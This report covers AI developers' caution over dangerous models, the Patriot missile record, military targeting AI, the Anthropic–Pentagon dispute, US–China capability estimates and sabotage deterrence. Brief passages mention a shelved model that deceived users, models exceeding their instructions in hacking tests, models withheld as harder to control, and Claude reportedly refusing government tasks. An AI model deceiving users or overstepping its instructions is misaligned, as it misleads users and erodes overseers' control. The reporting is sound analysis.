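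Some critics see AI developers' caution as advertising. Researchers made this charge against OpenAI over GPT-2, since calling a model too dangerous to release also tells the public how powerful it is. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a financial motive in 2026, when both were preparing to sell shares to the public. The charge is most plausible when a company gives up little by making the announcement. It fits the training pauses less well, because they delayed OpenAI's research. It hardly fits the shelving of GPT-6.1, because OpenAI had to say that its new product deceived users more than the old one. AISI's tests also support the claim that Astra is unusually capable at hacking, though a company can still benefit from publicity about a danger it does fear.

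Other critics think that caution is eroding. They can point to Anthropic dropping its pause commitment and to doubts about who does the assessing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The record of the models is mixed. OpenAI added monitoring, isolation and reviews during 2026, but it also released its first models rated Critical in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was its first external release rated High in AI self-improvement as well.

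Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but objects that a private company should not make such a decision. The objection applies even when the company decides well, because the same company runs the tests, sets the pass mark and profits from the release. Outside reviewers help only if they can check the results, and METR and Redwood had not yet been able to check those of OpenAI's repairs.

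Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying an Axios report of 24 November, says that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think some unreleased models may never be released because they are harder to control. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Neither company has announced a general halt. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk. OpenAI had never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

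## Fielded military systems: what was believed about them and how they performed

Armed forces also have to decide how far to trust a new system, and combat later shows whether they judged it well. The United States used its Patriot air-defence system, which can track a target by radar and fire at it automatically, in two wars with Iraq. In 1991, the US Army overestimated how many Iraqi missiles Patriot had destroyed. In 2003, Patriot stopped the missiles it was deployed to stop, but crews relied too much on its ability to tell missiles from aircraft, and it shot down two friendly jets.

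### Patriot's success rate in 1991

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot crews launched 158 interceptors. The House Committee on Government Operations' 1992 report *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* records how Patriot's official success rate fell.

| Source of the figure | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Officials during the war | 100% |
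| Testimony to Congress after the war | 96% |
| Later official assessments | 80%, then 70% |
| Army in 1992, Scuds destroyed | Up to 52% |
| Army in 1992, warheads destroyed with high confidence | 25% |
| Committee, using the Army's own method and evidence | A strong case for only 9% |

*Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reached a similar result. It found strong evidence of success, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for about 9% of engagements and weaker evidence for another 16%, which together make up the Army's 25%. The 9% includes only demonstrated successes, so the true rate may have been higher. GAO concluded that the data needed to determine it did not exist.

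The early claims came largely from Patriot's own computer. The interceptor exploded near a Scud and sprayed it with fragments, and the computer recorded a "probable kill" if the explosion was close to the target's calculated position. But it would still record a probable kill if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance at which the fragments were likely to destroy a warhead. The Scuds also broke up as they fell, so at least 45% of the interceptors went after debris or false targets.

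Army analysts then counted a lack of damage on the ground as evidence of success. Their main study of damage in Saudi Arabia relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days there. He or she reached each site days or weeks after impact, often when the crater had been filled in. The evaluation team came from the Patriot programme office, related Army offices and Raytheon, the manufacturer, all of which had an interest in a high score.

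Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, gave the committee a reasonable argument in Patriot's defence. A Scud warhead would demolish most houses, he said, and the cities under attack had suffered far less damage than that. But many Scuds fell in the desert or the sea, and some were duds even though no Patriot had engaged them. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied television footage of about 25 attempts and judged that all but two to four had missed by hundreds of metres. Another expert, Peter Zimmerman, objected that a Scud travels 35 metres between video frames, which makes a hit look like a miss. That could explain a small apparent miss but hardly one of several hundred metres. GAO, however, did not accept the footage as reliable data. The Army and Raytheon flatly denied that Patriot had scored few hits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's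 *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*.

In February 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot battery that had been running for over 100 hours failed to intercept it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a software error that grew the longer the system ran. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, which it could not store exactly. After 100 hours its clock was wrong by about a third of a second, enough to make the radar search for the Scud more than half a kilometre from its real position. Israel had warned two weeks earlier that Patriot lost accuracy over time, but Army officials assumed that crews did not run it for long periods. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

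The overestimate came too late to cause the original deployment, but it mattered for how the Army used Patriot next. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* that self-congratulation after the war turned into complacency and then into unwarranted trust in Patriot's automatic mode (Hawley, 2017). By his account, the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley had advised caution in 1992, so he has an interest in this version of events, but official inquiries into the next war also found that crews had learned to trust the system too much.

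### The friendly aircraft of 2003

Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot works in lower airspace, which it shares with friendly aircraft.

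On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by their flight path and by the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" signal. The criteria were broad because they covered every such missile in the world, not just Iraq's, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

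The battery's display showed the Tornado as a missile heading straight for the battery. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. They fired, killing both British airmen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

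The British inquiry listed the classification criteria, rules of engagement, training, identification procedures and airspace planning among the contributory factors. US Central Command emphasised the faulty transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators found that the soldiers had followed the rules. Both findings can be true, since the rules allowed a launch on a doubtful classification.

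Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that a battery in automatic mode would then fire at once. The interceptor flew towards the false track, and its seeker found a US Navy F-18. It destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

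The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas; eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But the board thought the largely automatic procedure was poorly suited to a war with 41,000 friendly flights. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the friendly-fire rate of 18% of engagements unacceptable.

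The 18% is the share of Patriot's engagements that were mistakes, not the share of friendly aircraft it mistook for missiles. It shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2% of engagements. A very low error rate can be acceptable against a mass attack but unacceptable when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles. A test that measures only how often the system recognises a missile would not show this.

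The board recommended more operator control, better sharing of information between air-defence systems and a repair of the identification system, which had already performed poorly in exercises. The board could not understand why nobody had fixed this problem. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), another cause was 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which operators lost the habit of tracking all the aircraft around them.

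After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled the batteries, allowed them to fire only with specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles for it to stop. The Army later improved supervision and taught operators to question the software, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

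### AI for targeting since 2023

Newer systems learn from data to recognise objects or suggest people as targets. The best-known claims about their errors concern Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that a manual check of several hundred names had found about 90% of them correct, and that the army then stopped requiring a full review of the intelligence behind each name. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

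If one name in ten is wrong, checking the target's sex will catch hardly any of the mistakes, because most of the people wrongly marked are also men. A thorough review that rejected 80 of 100 wrong names and kept all 900 correct ones would cut the error rate from 10% to about 2%. The 90% accuracy figure is uncertain, because the officers could compare the names only with other intelligence, and the army reportedly changed how strong a link to an armed group it required.

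The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. Outsiders cannot check the military's account or the officers' account against the targeting files. The officers agree with one another, which gives their description some weight, but their figures are weaker evidence than a published test.

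The American figures are better documented, though narrower. Maven Smart System is software that finds possible targets in satellite and drone images. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and roughly 30% for Maven in snow. Maven's advantage was speed. A targeting officer said he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with it and 30 without, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. US Central Command, which had used the software to help find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, said people checked its suggestions at every step.

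These numbers are more than two years old, and the software has changed since. They also measure only object recognition, which is one part of deciding whether an attack is lawful. Newer uses are known mostly through the press. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude models in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military also used them in the war with Iran. Neither account gives an error rate or describes what the models contributed to any particular strike.

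Saying that a human makes the decision does not fully answer questions about errors. Hawley concluded from his experience with Patriot that a system supervised by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Experiments such as Horowitz and Kahn's also show that people may follow an AI adviser when it is wrong. The value of a human check depends on how much time the person has, what other evidence is available and whether commanders accept a refusal.

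### Speed and testing at the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), signed an AI strategy that puts speed first. Its rationale, as The Cipher Brief summarises it, is that moving too slowly now carries more risk than moving imperfectly. Under the strategy, the department aims to field new commercial models within 30 days of public release, and its contracts are to permit any lawful use. A board can waive requirements that are not set by law, and the strategy treats slow testing and certification as an obstacle to remove.

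A serious argument for fielding unfinished systems is that armed forces need years to absorb a technology, so a country that waits for a finished product may start learning too late. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever connects them to operational data and command systems first. He also said that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was the gap between a prototype and a system that people trust in operations. Faster purchasing does little to close that gap.

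In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to about 45 and ended its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 to get an independent view of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth said the cuts would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but critics, including Democratic senators, said the services should not be the only judges of weapons they want to buy.

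Patriot's history supports the critics' case for independent evaluation, since the programme office and the manufacturer produced the inflated scores of 1991. It also shows the limits of testing. The independent testing office already existed during the Gulf War, and the Army did not act when its own tests before 2003 produced some of the same errors that later killed friendly aircrew. The 2025 cuts make an undetected failure more likely, though it is too early to connect them with the failure of any particular AI system.

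### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the US government's classified networks, and it won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Talks about wider use broke down in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

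Anthropic's argument about weapons was based on an assessment of AI's capability. Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that month that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them would endanger soldiers and civilians. He supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought that fully autonomous ones might become necessary. He said the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make them more reliable.

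In its public reply, the department hardly disputed the technical point. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want AI weapons that operated without human involvement, and that a company could not dictate the terms of the military's operational decisions. If one could, commanders would have to plan around a supplier's rules and might discover mid-operation that a model refused a task. In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to stop contractors from using Claude on defence work.

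On 20 November, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic would not let its software be used for battlefield management or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. That description is much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic had named, and it fits poorly with the military's reported use of Claude in Iran. Michael also said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

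The courts have split on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the department's position.

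Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives the appeals court majority's reasons for upholding Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The judges thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited times when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved these refusals. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the administration urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. The designation remains in force.

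The appeals court decided whether the department could treat a supplier's restrictions as a security risk, and neither ruling settles whether a frontier model could safely control a weapon. Anthropic's technical claim is plausible given how often advanced models exceeded their instructions in 2026, though most of that evidence comes from hacking tests. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which makes it less likely that the claim was only publicity. The department has a fair point that a weapon also fails if it stops working when a soldier needs it. A reliable weapon, in the engineering sense, neither attacks the wrong target nor refuses a legitimate order.

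### Race claims and the cost of delay

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI arms race has lowered the safety standard for military systems. They contrast this with the early nuclear industry, when the United States was in a real arms race with the Soviet Union. During that period Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed methods for deciding how much risk the public should bear from nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people. Because engineers could set such limits then, Khlaaf and West see rivalry with China as no excuse for doing without them.

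Khlaaf and West's second objection is to the tests. Engineers certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, whereas AI developers often present scores on general tasks as evidence that a model is fit for military work. Khlaaf and West describe an engineering scale whose least demanding level allows a safety function to fail in at most 10% of the cases where it is needed, and whose most demanding level allows 0.01%. A targeting system that is wrong about one person in ten would only just meet the lowest level. The comparison is loose, because the scale was made for protective equipment such as emergency shut-offs, but it shows how far apart the two standards are.

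The January strategy came out nine months after the paper and closely fits its description, openly accepting more risk for the sake of speed. This does not prove the race caused the change, since officials may also have wanted cheaper and simpler procurement. The paper's comparison with nuclear power also has a weakness, because a country can usually wait for a safer power station, while an army under attack loses people as it waits.

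The war in Ukraine shows that delaying the deployment of a useful system can lead to avoidable losses. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that software which guides a drone over the last part of its flight raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Russian jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone, and the software lets the drone continue its attack when that happens. A person still selects the target in most such systems. The figures come largely from people who build or use the drones, so they may be too favourable, but even half that improvement would save many drones and some of their crews.

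Khlaaf and West exclude human performance as a benchmark because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They are right that an average can hide this. If the software has a fault that appears in snow, it will affect every copy on the same day, whereas a hundred soldiers will not all make the same mistake. But a commander who decides against a machine has to use people instead, and people also attack the wrong targets. In 2003 an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery he mistook for an enemy one. A commander therefore needs to know the error rates of both the machine and the people it would replace.

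Suppose a new defensive system would save ten lives a month but its faults would kill three people a month, and six months of testing would reduce those deaths to one a month. Fielding it at once saves a net seven lives a month. Testing first saves none for six months and then a net nine a month, so it saves more lives overall only if the war lasts more than 27 months. If the faults would kill 12 people a month instead of three, fielding the untested system does more harm than good from the first day.

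The case for speed therefore depends on estimating the error rate through testing. A short trial in realistic conditions may be enough to tell a system that causes three deaths from one that causes 12, and an army can field the first while continuing to improve it. Hegseth's strategy would be easier to defend if the department had enlarged its testing office to keep up with faster fielding.

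## Estimates of a rival country's AI: the United States and China

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy takes competition with other countries for granted. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) observes that the strategy mentions "the AI arms race" in a passage about system architecture and never argues that there is one. How much risk such a race could justify depends partly on how close China is to the United States. Estimates published in 2026 put China between two and eight months behind.

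### What outsiders can observe

Released models are the best evidence of a rival country's AI capabilities. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and test them. Researchers also read the developers' papers, study satellite images of data centres and estimate how many chips each country has. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. But computing power doesn't measure capability directly, because a developer with few chips may use them well.

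Unreleased models are much harder to assess. If American companies held back their best models for five months before release and Chinese companies held back theirs for one, the real gap would be four months longer than the gap between release dates. Outsiders know even less about military AI. In their public threat assessment of March 2025, US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement concerns China's aims and does not show how well its military systems work.

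Evidence about China's AI capabilities may also become scarcer. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models.

### How large the gap is

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability. Britain's AISI compares models on hacking tasks, and Clark (2026) quotes its results in *Import AI 465*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models in several fields and examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026).

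| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models from any country, general ability | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, quoted by Clark | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
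| DeepSeek's own results, according to CAISI | The same, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | April 2026 | About 2 months |

Epoch AI measures how far China trails the United States by taking the best Chinese score on a given day and counting the time since the best American score was last at or below it. In December 2025, no Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months. The gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model. It is therefore shortest just after a strong Chinese model comes out, which is also when most people read about it.

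The scores are uncertain too. For Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models of 2025, Epoch's confidence interval runs from about 140 to 153. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 139, and GPT-5.2, released in December, scored 152. The interval therefore covers almost a year of progress.

Epoch's four-month figure measures how far open models lag behind the frontier. It does not measure China's position, although most leading Chinese models are open. A strong American open model would shorten the gap, but a closed Chinese model could not, however strong it was.

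AISI's figure has a different limit, because it covers only hacking. On 70 narrow tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) scored between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), so it was about eight months behind GPT-5 and five behind Opus 4.5. Because developers release models at irregular intervals, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 recommends, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, fitting a smooth trend line to each side's models and measuring the distance between the lines.

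CAISI uses a method from school testing, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>). CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

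| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, partly secret) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

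V4 Pro came within five points of Opus 4.6 or beat it on the first three tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the others. Leaked questions, training aimed at well-known benchmarks, or a real weakness in long or unfamiliar tasks could explain the pattern. CAISI chose its overall set of tests before seeing the results, which makes its eight-month estimate more credible than DeepSeek's two-month estimate.

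### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

In late 2024, many American officials and investors assumed that building a leading model required enormous spending and many advanced chips, which US export controls were supposed to keep from China. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company then little known outside the field, released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones and had a reported training cost of $6 million.

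A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in value in one day, the largest such loss in US stock market history. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". Senator Chuck Schumer soon used the phrase on the Senate floor, as Liu and Widder recall in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026). Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, according to a Cipher Brief article quoted in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

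DeepSeek had been underestimated. Its developers credited much of its success to better algorithms, which satellites cannot observe. But the reaction to R1 then overstated what DeepSeek had achieved. The $6 million figure came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model underlying R1, and covered only the final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it. R1 scores 139 on Epoch's index, compared with 141 for OpenAI's o3-mini, released 11 days later, and 147 for o3, released in April 2025. Almost two years after R1, 80,000 Hours still puts Chinese models about six months behind American ones. The fear that efficient training would ruin the market for chips did not last either, and in October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

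The American policy of competing with China on AI predates R1, but R1 gave politicians a vivid argument for it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2021 report in which a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned about China's progress. The commission asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. R1 may have had a more specific effect on monitoring. Six months after its release, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models.

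### Kimi K3, July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Within a day, it became the first Chinese model to lead the frontend coding ranking on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. But Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026).

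A technology executive quoted in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* went much further, predicting that the gap would soon disappear. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science advisory council, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He blamed blocked data centres, state regulation and proposals to require approval for frontier models.

A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a less dramatic picture. On 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable American models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards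 did not stop it from trying. The evaluators ran only a few tests, all on hacking, so they did not measure how far K3 trailed in other fields.

The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. He noted that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line, so anyone who had extended that line would have expected a model about this good. K3 mainly surprised people who had not been following the trend, or who treated first place in one coding ranking as a measure of general ability.

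K3 probably did little to form Sacks's view, and he seems to have used it to argue for a position he already held. He has put the American lead at six to nine months and argued that every month counts, and a rival about six months behind roughly fits that estimate. The policies he criticised also predated K3.

The White House said Moonshot had built K3 by distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, in this case Claude Fable's. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* mentions experts who doubt this, while Mowshowitz thinks distillation explains part of K3's strength but far from all of it. The dispute matters for forecasts because a company that depends heavily on American models can follow closely behind them, but would find it harder to overtake them and would slow somewhat if American progress slowed.

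### How much of a lead is enough?

Anthropic's Amodei argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. On that view, how much caution seems safe depends on the estimated lead. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, an eight-month lead would last 16 months and a four-month lead would last eight. A government that believed AISI's lowest estimate (four months) would therefore allow half as long a slowdown as one that believed CAISI's (eight months). Either lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend on American models or chips.

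In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, GovAI researcher Qian describes asking people in Washington how large the US lead over China would have to be before they felt able to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the worry no longer depends on measured performance, because people who see China behind on benchmarks look for a hidden Chinese advantage elsewhere.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. These are good reasons to doubt that China will suddenly overtake the United States. Still, the belief that China is catching up has some basis. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven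 months in 2026.

A gap measured in months can also mislead when progress speeds up. If American models start improving twice as fast, a four-month lag represents as much missed progress as an eight-month lag did before.

### Could the race rest on a mistake?

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, warned that AI experts might repeat the mistakes of the atomic and missile races. In both cases, talented, well-meaning people believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy that had in fact held back. In his account, the American effort mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner.

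Belfield feared that researchers would believe in an "AGI gap", perhaps because a rival seemed to have more than a 10% chance of building AGI first. They might then campaign for a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year. If the rival was not in fact racing, the project would bring AGI closer while its safety problems remained unsolved. He advised making sure that a race exists before joining it and being wary of secrecy, which had kept evidence against both earlier gaps from people who could have used it. He also reminded scientists that such projects cannot succeed without them.

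*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes a shorter version of the argument and adds that progress in AI is easy to fake, so a country might copy an ability that its rival never had.

The same article concedes that American scientists were "surely right" to lead the atomic effort in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. The stronger lesson from these cases is therefore to look for better evidence and be willing to stop when it arrives.

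Belfield also chose a handful of races that turned out to be mistaken, so they cannot show how often such fears are wrong. He acknowledged that governments have underestimated rivals too, as the United States did with the first Soviet atomic bomb. DeepSeek's R1 is a recent example of this, and a government that assumed every alarm was false would have been even less prepared for it.

Today's evidence is also better than it was in 1942, because anyone can download a Chinese model a few months behind the best. A mistake about China is therefore more likely to be about what its government wants to build, as it was in the missile gap.

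An October 2026 article in *Foreign Policy*, summarised in Russian by Minval, argues that Washington misjudges China's AI by focusing on model performance. According to the article, the best Chinese models are only months behind US models, but China judges success by how widely people and companies use AI. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In mid-September 2026, seven of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese.

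Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes a similar case and adds that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. But adoption is also hard to measure. The *Foreign Policy* article acknowledges it is unclear what the 70% refers to, and Qian warns against treating Chinese government targets as achievements. Popularity on OpenRouter may mostly show that developers like cheap models.

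The right measure depends on what a government fears. The rival's best model, even if it is unreleased, matters most to a government that fears a sudden military advantage, while adoption matters more to one that fears losing markets or influence. The article's own safety example is also a reason to count copies. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, then released them. Developers have since downloaded the model more than 1.4 million times, and nobody can switch those copies off.

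In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre objects to calling this competition an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which rivals' military budgets grow abnormally fast because of their competition. Budgets normally grow by 4 to 5% a year, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7% of its budget.

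That figure is out of date. A more basic problem with the test is that competition in software could become very dangerous long before it met Wallace's definition. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a single year, its whole budget would have grown by only 0.7%.

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which describes the kind of spiral in Jervis's model, and he worries that belief in a race will lead armed forces to cut back on testing. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers, under schedule pressure, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect that later contributed to a crash that killed 19 people. No foreign rival caused that hurry, which suggests dropping the word "race" would remove only some of the pressure.

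### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang started from the danger of a decisive lead. They argued that if a state saw a rival close to sole control of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, it would sabotage the rival's project, perhaps with a cyberattack and, if that failed, by bombing data centres. Because every state could expect this response, none would gain by trying to pull ahead.

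Hendrycks and his co-authors called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is usually obvious, but under MAIM it threatens to attack before its rival has finished, so it has to know what the rival is building. They wanted states to monitor and discuss one another's projects and develop ways to verify their purpose. They also wanted data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

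The AI Frontiers article doubts that states could watch each other well enough. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but R1 showed that a better algorithm can matter as much. A breakthrough might also happen too quickly for spies to report. Dozens of teams at different sites could contribute to a breakthrough, and spying on them might look like an attempt to steal their work. If the United States saw China buying chips for a national cloud-computing service, it might mistake the purchase for a bid for superintelligence and attack.

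Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose one large AI project in a hundred is such a bid, and analysts flag 90% of these bids but also 5% of ordinary projects. Among 1,000 projects, they would flag 9 real bids and about 50 ordinary projects, so around 85% of their warnings would be false. A state that attacked after every warning would mostly destroy harmless data centres and might start a war. If it demanded much stronger evidence before attacking, it could miss a real bid.

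It is also unclear what would count as crossing the line. The same models can write software, run a factory or help design their successors, and their abilities improve gradually. Defenders of the proposal could answer that vagueness helps, because a developer who does not know where the line is may stay well away from it. That works only if the developer is cautious and the rival is patient, since a frightened government could decide that an ordinary project had already crossed the line.

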